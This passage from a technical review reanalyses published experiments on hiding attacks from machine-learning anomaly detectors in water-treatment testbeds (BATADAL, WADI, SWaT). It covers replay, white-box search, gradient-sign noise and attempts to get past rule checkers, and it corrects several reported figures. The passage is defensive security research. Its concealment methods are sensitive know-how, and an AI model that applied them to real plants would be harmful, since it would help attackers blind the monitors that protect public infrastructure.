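Erba and colleagues then limited the attacker to *k* signals and varied *k*. The table shows some of the results. The full results are in Erba's doctoral dissertation, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023).

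| Dataset and baseline | Signals altered | Replay | White-box search | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, 0.60 | 40 of 43 (93%) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | 35 (81%) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| | 25 (58%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| | 10 (23%) | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| | 4 (9%) | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| | 2 (5%) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | One PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, 0.68 | 80 of 82 (98%) | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
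| | 70 (85%) | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 60 (73%) | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| | 30 (37%) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| | 10 (12%) | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | 4 (5%) | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| | 3 (4%) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| | One PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The white-box search cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering four of the 82 signals. Erba and colleagues report this result in their abstract. BATADAL was harder to attack. Altering four of its 43 signals, a larger share, lowered recall only to 0.35, and altering two barely lowered it.

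Altering so few signals can be enough partly because the detector averages the squared residuals across all signals. Suppose the threshold is 0.010 and an anomaly gives three of 82 signals a residual of 0.8 each, while the other 79 have residuals of 0.07. The mean squared residual is then 0.028, and the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker reduces the three large residuals to 0.3, the mean falls to 0.008 and the alarm stops, although all three signals still fit badly. An anomaly is harder to hide this way if it affects many signals, as a disturbance in a connected pipe network may.

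The choice of signals matters as well as their number. Erba and colleagues first let the attacker alter every signal, recorded which ones changed most often during each attack, and then let the attacker alter only those. They call this a best case for the attacker, and it depends on hindsight. The set could also differ from one attack to the next, so the result doesn't mean the same four sensors would hide all 15 attacks on WADI.

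As an alternative based on the plant's layout, the researchers gave the attacker the signals of one PLC. The white-box search then lowered recall to 0.12 on WADI and 0.34 on BATADAL. However, one PLC covers far more signals in WADI, where three PLCs share 103 sensors (about 34 each), than in BATADAL, where nine PLCs average fewer than five signals each. The WADI result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker with access to only a handful of sensors.

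An attacker in a single station may also be unable to read signals from elsewhere. When Erba and colleagues trained the attacker's learned model on only one PLC's signals, the detector's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 on BATADAL and from 0.36 to 0.45 on WADI, so the attack still worked but less well. They assume this restriction doesn't affect replay or the white-box search. That is clearly right for replay but doubtful for the search, because the average residual depends on every signal, and an attacker who can't read most of them can't tell whether a given change would prevent the alarm.

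Other researchers have also found that altering a minority of sensors can be enough to hide an attack. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks from an LSTM predictor for SWaT by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors. That is 24 per cent of the sensors, a much larger share than on WADI, although the number altered is slightly smaller.

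### Why replaying part of the signals can raise recall

Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 signals raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94. The concealment made the detector flag steps that it had missed without it.

Erba explains this with two cameras that watch the same public square. If an attacker replays old footage on one camera only, anyone who compares the two pictures will notice that they don't match. Signals in a plant are related in the same way, because they all depend on one physical state. For a linear process, Erba writes the readings *y* at time *k* as

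$$y_k = Cx_k + Du_k$$

where *x* is the state of the process, *u* is the control input, and the matrices *C* and *D* describe how the readings depend on them. Partial replay takes some entries of *y* from an earlier time and leaves the rest current. Unless the plant was in nearly the same state at both times, no single state could have produced the mixture. An autoencoder trained on normal data has learned which readings occur together, so it reconstructs the mixture badly.

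In the example with 82 signals, suppose the attacker replays 30 of them, including the three with large residuals. This removes the three large residuals, but the mismatch gives every signal a residual of 0.15. The mean squared residual is then 0.0225, which triggers the alarm again.

The conflict should be greatest roughly where there are the most pairs of one replayed and one current signal. With *k* of *n* signals replayed, there are *k*(*n* − *k*) such pairs, which is largest when *k* is half of *n*. For BATADAL this is at 21 or 22 signals, and recall peaked at 25. For WADI it is at 41, and recall peaked at 30. The match is only approximate because some signals are much more closely related than others.

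Replay also removes traces of the original anomaly, so recall can be lower even when there are more mixed pairs. Replaying 40 of BATADAL's signals produces 120 mixed pairs and a recall of 0.25. When only two are replayed, there are 82 mixed pairs, but recall is 0.73 because nearly all the evidence of the anomaly is still in the data.

### Does replay need 95 per cent of the signals?

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the number of alarms if the attacker can alter less than 95 per cent of the signals. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* repeats the figure without qualification, stating that replay performs poorly below 95 per cent. The measured recall values contradict this claim on both datasets.

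On BATADAL, replaying 40 of the 43 signals (93 per cent) lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.25. With 35 signals (81 per cent), recall was above the baseline, and there are no measurements in between. On WADI, replaying 85 per cent of the signals still lowered recall. Replay raised recall only in the tests with 15 to 60 signals. With ten or fewer, recall was below the baseline again, and with three it was 0.40, lower than in any other test with fewer than 80.

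The description of the one-PLC test on WADI is also wrong. Erba and colleagues write that recall "increases to 0.64" under replay, and the dissertation repeats this, but recall fell slightly from its baseline of 0.68.

An attacker needn't alter every signal that a limit allows. On WADI, an attacker who can alter 30 signals would reduce the detector's recall to 0.89 by replaying all 30, but to 0.40 by replaying only the best three. The result for a limit of 30 should therefore be 0.40 or lower, and replay on WADI is useful to an attacker with as few as three well-chosen signals. With the learned model, recall was 0.27 for three to five signals and 0.45 for 30, so its result for a limit of 30 should likewise be 0.27 or lower.

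On BATADAL, by contrast, the results support a weaker version of the claim. No set of two to 35 individually chosen signals lowered recall when replayed. But Erba and colleagues chose the signals that the white-box search had changed most often, which are not necessarily good ones to replay. When they replayed the signals of a single PLC, recall dropped to 0.36, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 for two to ten individually chosen signals. Signals from one PLC probably belong to the same part of the network, so replaying them together would preserve many of the closest relations between signals.

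On both datasets, replay removes almost all alarms only if it covers almost all signals. On WADI, replaying 80 of the 82 signals still left a recall of 0.15, twice the value for a full replay.

### Smaller recordings and other detectors

The black-box attacker needs normal data to train on, so Erba and colleagues also tested how much it needs. On BATADAL, the attack was nearly as effective with a quarter of the year's data (the detector's recall was 0.16) as with all of it (0.14). With a tenth, recall rose to 0.25 and the results varied more between training runs. On WADI, the attack was stronger with less data, as recall fell from 0.31 with all the data to 0.24 with a quarter. They attribute this improvement to the repetitive operation of a small plant.

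For the smallest WADI sample (5 per cent, or about 16 hours), the paper gives 0.24 in the main text but 0.50 in an appendix. The lower value is more likely to be correct because it fits the results for larger samples and the appendix's comment that less data helped. The 16 hours may not be consecutive, because Erba and colleagues drew each sample at random from the normal data, ten times per sample size. If they drew individual readings from the whole 14 days, the sample covers far more operating conditions than an attacker would record in 16 consecutive hours.

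To test whether the learned model also works against other detectors, the researchers fed its BATADAL output to two more networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for local patterns across neighbouring time steps. They rebuilt both from the published descriptions because the original software wasn't public.

| Detector | No concealment | Learned model, all signals | Learned model, 10 signals | Replay, all signals | Replay, 20 signals |
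|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.93 |
| LSTM | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.90 |
| CNN | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.96 |

The attack removed between 73 and 81 per cent of the correct detections from each detector, so it does not depend on the target being an autoencoder. Partial replay also backfired against all three, which supports the explanation that it breaks relations that any of these networks would learn. Erba and colleagues conclude that the attack's success is independent of the detector, but this is too broad because all three networks learned from the same recording by minimising the same kind of error. They also ran this comparison only on BATADAL, although the learned model had been weaker on WADI. Later work by the same group covers detectors that work on other principles.

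### What the recall figures leave out

Erba and colleagues altered only the time steps labelled as anomalous and computed recall on those steps alone. This is a sensible way to measure how much of an alarm disappears, but it doesn't cover what happens when an attack ends. A tank that has been overfull for hours doesn't return to its normal level when the label ends, so the reported level may jump from the false value to the true one. The detector also averages its error over a window, so altered readings affect its output for a short time afterwards. An alarm then would count as a false positive and leave recall unchanged, but it might alert an operator that something is wrong. Such alarms would raise the false-positive rate under concealment, but the study reports that rate only for the unaltered data.

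Recall by time step also does not show how many attacks went entirely undetected. The BATADAL attacks last between 24 and 110 hours, according to Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues. If a recall of 0.14 were spread evenly across the attacks, a 24-hour attack would still produce more than three hours of alarms, and a 110-hour attack about 15. Alternatively, a couple of attacks might account for all the remaining alarms while the rest produced none.

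### Five staged anomalies in the real plant

Erba and colleagues also installed the autoencoder detector in the WADI testbed and attacked it while the plant was running. They trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 sensors read every ten seconds. In a seven-hour run without anomalies, it raised two ten-minute false alarms, which took up almost 5 per cent of the run. The equivalent figure on the recorded data was 1 per cent, so this detector was probably weaker than the one in the main experiments.

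They then manipulated the plant's actuators to reproduce five anomalies from the WADI dataset, lasting between one and 22 minutes. Without concealment, the detector caught four and missed one that lasted ten minutes. When either the white-box search or the learned model was used to conceal the anomalies, it caught none. Erba and colleagues report that all the anomalies were misclassified, but excluding the one the detector missed anyway, each method hid four out of four.

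Four cases can't establish a success rate, since a method that hides only half of all anomalies would have a 1 in 16 chance of hiding all four. The attacker could also alter every sensor, so the test doesn't support the claim that altering a few is enough. Erba and colleagues simulated substituting the readings and didn't break into the plant's network. The test does show that both methods can work on data nobody has seen in advance and produce the altered values before the next reading.

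### Tests on newer detectors

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2020 experiment with newer detectors. In their 2026 comparison, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues used the concealment that the BATADAL organisers had built into their attacks, so they did not vary the number of signals an attacker could alter.

The closest test is in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025), which attacks GDN and an extension of it, TopoGDN. Both detectors learn a graph of the relations between sensors. The attacker knows this graph and can query the detector, but can alter at most five sensors, each by at most a tenth of its range. The attacker cannot alter the sensor whose alarm they want to change, so they have to alter its neighbours.

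| Detector and dataset | F1, unaltered | F1, five random sensors | F1, five chosen sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Newer designs that explicitly model relations between sensors are evidently still vulnerable to changes in a few sensors. But these figures cannot be compared with the recall values from 2020, because Xaviar and Ardakanian count both hidden anomalies and induced false alarms as successes, and both lower F1. In the column for random sensors, the attacker replaces the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with random values, without trying to hide anomalies. This alone accounts for about three quarters of the fall in F1 for GDN on WADI. False alarms are a likely cause, because random values break the relations between signals much as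 partial replay does.

Xaviar and Ardakanian report that F1 fell on average by 36.07 per cent for TopoGDN and 50.45 per cent for GDN, but their results show that these figures are percentage points. Relative to the scores on unaltered data, the falls are 41 and 57 per cent. Both averages include a third dataset, from air-quality sensors.

Random changes can also mislead in the other direction, by making a detector look safe. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) examines a detector for a hydraulic system that condenses its residuals into eight numbers. The detector flagged 82.8 per cent of random distortions of a single channel, at a false-positive rate of 3.18 per cent. The audit then covered subsets of one to four channels, each paired with a possible attacker goal. For 64.7 per cent of these pairs, some small change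 to the channels would serve the goal while leaving the eight numbers unchanged to a first approximation.

This is partly because an attacker who can change the scale and offset of three channels has six quantities to adjust. If the detector checks only four numbers, some combination of the six will leave all four unchanged. The detector was blind in at least 98.9 per cent of the pairs when it checked four numbers or fewer, and in none when it kept all 85 residuals. The attacker's goal also mattered. For the same pair of channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the measure of how much evidence an attack must leave varied almost a thousandfold across four goals. A limit such as "four sensors" therefore describes an attacker only in part, and a test should also state which sensors they are and what the attacker is trying to achieve.

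## Adding small noise to plant data: the 2021 SWaT and WADI study

An attacker can be restricted by limiting how many sensors they alter, or by letting them alter every signal only slightly. Jia and colleagues tested the second restriction in 2021 on the SWaT and WADI recordings. Their detector was an LSTM predictor with a CUSUM for each sensor. Goh and colleagues had applied this design to the first stage of SWaT, and Jia and colleagues rebuilt it for all six stages of SWaT and all three of WADI. Their strongest noise cut the detector's accuracy on SWaT from 89.40 to 28.84 per cent. This drop overstates the attacker's success, because most of it consists of false alarms and part of it comes from a change in the labels.

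### What 1 or 10 per cent of noise means

The attacker computes the noise from the gradient of the network's prediction error, which measures how fast the error would rise or fall with a small change in each input signal. Gradient-sign noise uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every signal by the same fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. To hide an anomaly, the attacker reverses all the directions so that the error shrinks. The attacker needs white-box access because the gradient depends on the network's parameters.

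Small changes can add up when they all push the prediction the same way. Suppose a prediction depends on 25 sensors, and a change in any one of them moves the prediction by 0.3 times that change. Changing one sensor by 0.01 moves the prediction by 0.003, but changing all 25 by 0.01 in the same direction moves it by 0.075.

Because the shift is a fixed size, it can overshoot when an attacker is trying to hide an anomaly. If the residual was 0.03, a shift of 0.075 changes it to −0.045, which is larger in magnitude. An attacker who wants false alarms doesn't have this problem, because a larger error always helps. This may be one reason why false alarms outnumber hidden anomalies in most of the results.

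Jia and colleagues describe the noise as a percentage of the original value, but their formula adds or subtracts a fixed 0.01 or 0.1 on readings scaled from 0 to 1, so the noise is a percentage of the sensor's range. For a level meter with a range of 1,000 millimetres, 10 per cent means 100 millimetres whether the tank is nearly empty or nearly full. Even 1 per cent, or 10 millimetres, is large compared with how fast the water level changes. In the three seconds of historian data quoted earlier, the level rose by about 0.2 millimetres per second. Noise that raised one reading by 10 millimetres and lowered the next by 10 would make the level appear to move about a hundred times as far as it normally does in a second.

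A pump is either off (0) or on (1), so changing its value by 1 or 10 per cent would produce a meaningless reading. Jia and colleagues therefore let the noise switch a pump completely, a change of 1, and move a valve by 0.5, the step between its three states (moving, closed and open). They tested noise on the sensors only and on all signals, each at 1 and 10 per cent. The percentage applies only to the sensors, so a pump in the "all signals, 1 per cent" test can still change by its full range. Most pumps and valves do not change, because their gradient is zero.

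### The published scores

| Plant | Noise | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 89.40% |
| | Sensors, 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 52.38% |
| | Sensors, 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 48.78% |
| | All signals, 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 51.85% |
| | All signals, 10% | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 28.84% |
| WADI | None | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71.36% |
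| | Sensors, 1% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 52.85% |
| | Sensors, 10% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 49.88% |
| | All signals, 1% | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33.28% |
| | All signals, 10% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 32.23% |

Jia and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of around 50 per cent. This matches the results for the strongest noise, which lowered accuracy by 60.6 percentage points on SWaT and 39.1 on WADI. Averaged over all four settings, the losses are 43.9 and 29.3 points.

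The noise looks more effective when judged by accuracy than by recall. The strongest noise on SWaT produced the lowest accuracy, but recall was 0.84, almost the same as without noise. On WADI, altering all the signals raised recall from 0.70 to at least 0.95. These settings failed if the attacker wanted to hide anomalies.

Other learned detectors are also sensitive to this kind of noise. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, 2022) reports that gradient noise reduced the overall performance of several detectors, including graph networks, to as low as 0 per cent. Here too, it is unclear how much of the fall comes from missed anomalies.

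### Reconstructing the errors

Precision *P*, recall *R* and accuracy *A* together determine the share γ of time steps that counted as anomalous. As fractions of all steps, the hits are *Rγ* and the misses are (1 − *R*)*γ*. Precision gives the false alarms, which are the hits multiplied by (1 − *P*)/*P*. Since every error is either a miss or a false alarm,

$$1-A=(1-R)\gamma+R\gamma\,\frac{1-P}{P}=\gamma\left(1-2R+\frac{R}{P}\right)$$

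$$\gamma=\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

For SWaT without noise this gives 0.1060/0.1758, or 60 per cent, and for the strongest noise 0.7116/6.32, or 11 per cent. Rounding precision and recall to two decimals can't explain the difference, because the first share could lie only between 57 and 64 per cent and the second between 10.7 and 11.8.

A simpler check confirms that the two rows can't have the same labels. If 600 of every 1,000 steps were anomalous in the last row, a recall of 0.84 would mean 504 hits. With a precision of 0.12, the detector would have raised 4,200 alarms in 1,000 steps, which is impossible.

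The next table applies the formula to every row. Misses and false alarms are per 1,000 time steps.

| Plant | Noise | Anomalous share | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | None | 60% | 84 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| | Sensors, 1% | 60% | 282 | 195 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| | Sensors, 10% | 70% | 294 | 218 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| | All signals, 1% | 50% | 250 | 231 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
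| | All signals, 10% | 11% | 18 | 694 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| WADI | None | 39% | 118 | 169 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| | Sensors, 1% | 39% | 136 | 335 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | Sensors, 10% | 40% | 132 | 369 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| | All signals, 1% | 35% | 14 | 653 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | All signals, 10% | 34% | 17 | 661 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the last SWaT row, false alarms make up 97 per cent of the errors. The alarm was on for 79 per cent of the recording, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

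On WADI, altering all the signals kept the alarm on almost permanently, with a false-positive rate of at least 0.99 after allowing for rounding. A detector that always raised the alarm would have had an accuracy and a precision of about 0.34 on these labels, close to the published figures. Even without noise, the tested detector flagged 28 per cent of normal steps, so few operators would have kept using it.

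The weakest noise gives the clearest evidence of concealment. With 1 per cent noise on the SWaT sensors, the share of anomalous steps was the same as in the baseline, but recall fell from 0.86 to 0.53 and the false-positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.49. The detector then flagged anomalous steps only slightly more often than normal ones, so its alarms carried almost no information. On WADI, the same noise lowered recall only from 0.70 to 0.65.

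The change in labels also distorts the size of the fall in accuracy. If the anomalous share had stayed at 60 per cent under the strongest noise, a recall of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.78 would have given an accuracy of 59 per cent. That is a loss of 30 points, half the published one. This comparison is rough because different labels would probably have changed recall as well.

### Labels that change with the data

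The shares differ because Jia and colleagues relabelled the data after each alteration. Relabelling was sensible because altered values that reach the PLCs can change the plant's real state. If the state does change, the old labels may be wrong and shouldn't be used to score the detector.

For SWaT, they used the operators' acceptable range for each sensor and labeled a time step anomalous if a reading fell outside its range. WADI has no published ranges, so they used the range seen in normal operation plus a small tolerance. However, they applied these ranges to the altered readings, and because the data were recorded, the plant couldn't react to the changes. The new labels are therefore based on the attacker's reported readings, which may differ from what happened in the tank.

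Suppose the acceptable maximum is 1,000 millimetres, the true level is 1,050 and the attacker reports 950. The tank is overfull and the detector stays silent, so the attacker has succeeded in hiding the problem. After relabelling, however, the step counts as normal and the detector's silence counts as correct. The opposite error occurs when noise pushes a harmless reading out of range and the resulting alarm counts as a correct detection. Jia and colleagues recognise this second effect and use it to explain why precision, recall and F1 are sometimes higher with 10 per cent noise than with 1 per cent.

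Relabelling doesn't explain why 60 per cent of the unaltered SWaT recording counts as anomalous. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) count 53,900 of the 449,919 steps in the same attack recording as anomalous, or 12 per cent. With that share, the baseline precision and recall would imply an accuracy of 98 per cent, well above the published 89.40 per cent. Jia and colleagues state that readings leave the acceptable ranges only in attack scenarios. Tanks may stay out of range for some time after an attack ends, but this seems unlikely to multiply the anomalous share by five.

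The last row, at 11 per cent, is much closer to the original labels. Perhaps the noise pulled about half of all steps back into range, or perhaps the rows used different sets of labels. The published precision and recall may also be averages over sensors or plant stages, in which case the reconstruction wouldn't hold exactly. Jia and colleagues caution that people labelled the data by hand and may have made mistakes, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

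If the attacker falsifies only the reports, researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the labels from the unaltered recording. If the altered values also reach the controllers, researchers need a simulated or real plant that responds to those values. In either case, publishing the four counts for every row would let readers see whether the labels had changed.

### What the rule checker caught

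Jia and colleagues then added a second monitor, the SWaT rule checker, whose 23 rules cover 20 actuators and 11 sensors. They could not repeat this test on WADI, which had no rule checker.

With 10 per cent noise on all signals, the rule checker caught 88.12 per cent of the altered data. Of the data it caught, 71.28 per cent broke the same rule, while seven rules were never broken. At a plant with a slightly different set of rules, the checker might have caught far less.

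The accuracy on the rest was 86.11 per cent, nearly the same as without noise. However, the same algebra implies that 81 to 91 per cent of the data in that row was anomalous, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored about as well. Jia and colleagues describe the figure once as the detector's accuracy on data that got past the rules and once as its accuracy after the rule checker had caught most of the attacks. The high anomalous share would make sense if the figure were a joint score for both monitors, with the data the rule checker caught counted as correctly flagged anomalies, but this is only a guess.

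In a further search, the attacker used the rule checker's verdicts. The altered data then passed the checker, and the detector's accuracy was 39.56 per cent.

| Data, 10% noise on all signals | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied anomalous share | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.84% | 11% | 0.78 |
| After the rule checker | 0.91 | 0.93 | 86.11% | 81–91% | 0.41–0.93 |
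| Altered to pass the rules | 0.14 | 0.76 | 39.56% | 12–13% | 0.66 |

The attack avoided alarms from the rule checker, but the detector still flagged 76 per cent of the anomalous steps and 66 per cent of the normal ones, so its alarm was on about two thirds of the time. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack deceives both monitors, but it wasn't stealthy if stealth means avoiding alarms from all the monitors present. It hid 24 per cent of the anomalous steps from both monitors, compared with the 14 per cent that the detector missed without noise, although the two figures are based on different labels.

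The search also depends on many pass-or-fail results from the rule checker. On a live system, every failed attempt would raise an alarm, so the attacker would need a private copy of the checker or some other way to test data without being noticed.

### Why every monitor belongs in the test

An anomalous step goes unnoticed only if no monitor raises an alarm at that step. Separate scores for each monitor can't show how often this happens. Two monitors that each miss half of the anomalous steps might together miss anywhere from none to half of them, depending on how many they both miss. The total number of steps with false alarms also depends on this overlap, because an operator has to deal with the alarms from both monitors.

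The joint test on SWaT covered only one noise setting. Jia and colleagues point out that small changes to sensor readings rarely affect the rules, because most rules depend on the states of pumps and valves. The rule checker might therefore have missed much of the 1 per cent sensor noise, which sharply reduced the detector's recall. This setting has no joint score, so the combination most relevant to concealment remains untested.

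Engineers can derive a checker's rules from operating data or from the plant's requirements and design documents, as Maiti, Yoong and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which rules derived from data flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 recorded attacks. The others affected stages without suitable sensors or stayed within normal operating noise. A checker that catches 88 per cent of crude noise may therefore still miss more than half of the attacks that the noise is meant to conceal.

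A similar problem arises in electricity grids, where operators routinely check whether measurements fit the network's physical equations and reject those that don't. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), early attacks on learned grid detectors used gradient-sign noise, a technique from image recognition, which could not be both highly effective and stealthy. In newer studies, attackers start with falsified measurements that already pass the physical check and add only noise that keeps them passing.

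### Noise that must respect physical relations

In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) count an alteration as successful only if the classifier gives the wrong answer and the data still satisfy a set of constraints, which act as the second monitor. For SWaT and WADI, they learned the constraints from normal data, as a weighted sum of signals that stays close to zero. On the SWaT test data, this sum averaged about 0.01 for normal readings and 0.17 for anomalous ones.

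All the attacks had the same L2 norm limit of 0.4 on scaled data. Ordinary gradient noise succeeded in 32.8 per cent of cases on SWaT and 1.0 per cent on WADI, while noise designed to respect the constraints succeeded in 91.2 and 25.6 per cent. A low success rate for ordinary noise is therefore weak evidence that a combination of monitors is safe.

The WADI results also depended on how long the attacker searched. With a small search budget, an older method that respects the constraints succeeded in 3.8 per cent of cases, mainly because the search was so limited. With a large budget it succeeded in 28.0 per cent, slightly below the 28.8 per cent that Nishad and colleagues then reached with their own method.

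These figures don't measure concealment either. At least in the tests that added the same noise to many readings, Nishad and colleagues started from normal readings that the classifier had recognised correctly, so every success was a false alarm. The noise succeeded in 49.6 per cent of cases on SWaT and 12.2 per cent on WADI. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous readings, unlike a detector trained only on normal data. Its learned weighted sum is a much weaker check than a set of engineering rules that include time delays.

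A true conservation law might be harder for an attacker to satisfy. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, tested one on 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Their model estimates pedestrian flow through the street network, and the detector also checks that the number of people entering a junction matches the number leaving it, allowing for known kinds of sources such as building entrances and transit stops. The attacker controlled five counters and optimised the changes to their readings with full knowledge of the detector. All the detectors compared had a false-positive rate of 0.011, which avoids the main ambiguity in the 2021 results.

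Without the conservation check, the detector scored 0.21 on a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds, about the same as the best published detector (0.20). With the check, it scored 0.48 and had a median detection delay of 64 hours, while none of the detectors without the check caught the typical attack within a week. Replacing the street network with a graph that linked each counter to its nearest neighbours removed most of the protection against optimised attacks, although the detector still recognised simpler ones. The protection seems to come from the physical law and not merely from comparing nearby sensors.

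The check offers less protection as the attacker gains access to more counters. With one counter, an attacker could misplace 9.4 per cent of the city's pedestrian traffic in the unconstrained model and 4.3 per cent in the constrained one. With twenty counters, the unconstrained figure was 62.8 per cent, and the check lowered it by only about twelve percentage points. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that the approach could also work for metered water, but they tested only hourly counts of people. They also used only one attack algorithm and note that a stronger one would reduce the advantage.

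### Training on altered data

Jia and colleagues also used their altered data to train two classifiers to recognise such alterations. One was a small neural network and the other was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained each on equal numbers of original and altered readings and tested it on all four kinds of noise. The table gives the accuracy on SWaT, with the neural network first. A classifier that labelled everything original would score 0.50.

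| Trained on | Tested on sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | All signals, 1% | All signals, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.99 |
| All signals, 1% | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| All signals, 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

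Both classifiers were almost perfect on the noise they had trained on. Classifiers trained on strong noise usually failed on weak noise, and those trained on altered pumps and valves didn't recognise 1 per cent noise on the sensors alone. The random forest trained on the weakest noise recognised all four kinds. On WADI, the random forest scored at least 0.99 in every combination, while the neural network again failed on sensor noise after training on noise in all signals.

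Jia and colleagues conclude that such a defence is hard to build without information about the altered data. The results support this for the neural network on both plants. For the random forest, the results suggest only that a defender should train on the smallest noise that matters.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well both classifiers would perform in practice. If Jia and colleagues assigned readings to the training and test data at random, readings taken one second apart would appear in both. Nearly all readings in a plant are also genuine, and at one reading per second, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them would raise 864 false alarms a day. The attacker did not try to evade the classifiers, although an attacker with white-box access to the anomaly detector might well have it to the classifiers too. Jia and colleagues add that they used only the recorded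 attacks, so the methods may not work for other kinds of attack.

These classifiers run alongside the detector and check for signs of alteration. Strictly, adversarial training means retraining the detector itself on altered examples with the correct labels. Mustafa and colleagues came closer to this. They generated 112,480 altered samples from the SWaT attack recording, added them to normal data and trained three classifiers. They reported an accuracy of 95 per cent on the original attack recording.

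The study's counts show that the best classifier found 34,060 of the 53,900 anomalous steps, a recall of 0.63, with no false alarms. The random forest found none and still had an accuracy of 88 per cent. The study's tables give the random forest a recall of 1.0 because they treat normal operation as the class to be detected, so "recall" there means the share of normal steps that the classifier recognised. The best classifier's "false-positive rate" of 0.37 is likewise the share of attack steps that it missed.

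The test recording was also not entirely new to the classifiers, because the altered samples used in retraining came from it. Mustafa and colleagues did not test the retrained classifiers on altered data, so their experiment measures whether training on altered samples helps detect ordinary attacks, not whether it protects against noise.

Two studies from other fields address that question more directly. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) concerns an LSTM detector for networks inside vehicles.

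The detector in that study was at least 98.95 per cent accurate against four kinds of gradient-based attack after it was trained on gradient-sign examples. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used medical data and added altered samples only from the patients whose readings were most regular. Compared with training on all patients, this raised recall by 16.2 per cent against black-box attacks but by only 3.93 per cent against white-box attacks, which Jia and colleagues used.

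Building physical knowledge into a model may help more than training it on additional altered examples. *LogiC-Diff* (2026) describes models with built-in specifications of valid behaviour, including how signals should follow one another over time. These models were consistently more robust to white-box gradient attacks than models with adversarial training. The measures were prediction error and the share of specifications satisfied, so the result doesn't translate directly into recall.

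A stronger attack algorithm might defeat any of these defences. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) instead proposes certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change the detector's decision. It measures size by dynamic time warping, a distance that allows one series to be stretched in time to match another. The guarantee holds against any attack algorithm, but only up to the certified distance. A guarantee that covers 1 per cent noise on the sensors may not cover switching a single pump, which changes the pump's signal by its full range.

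A further limit on the 2021 results is that SWaT and WADI are smaller than industrial plants, as Jia and colleagues note. They leave open whether an attacker could combine the noise with an attack that breaks the system. They also worked on finished recordings, and altering each one took four to six hours.

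## How much the data were changed: pattern-based and optimised concealment compared

In image recognition, researchers usually keep adversarial changes too small for people to see. That limit makes little sense in a plant, where the altered readings go to a detector and replace the true ones. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, argue that human perception matters less here because a tank level, unlike a picture, means little without the state of the other sensors and actuators.

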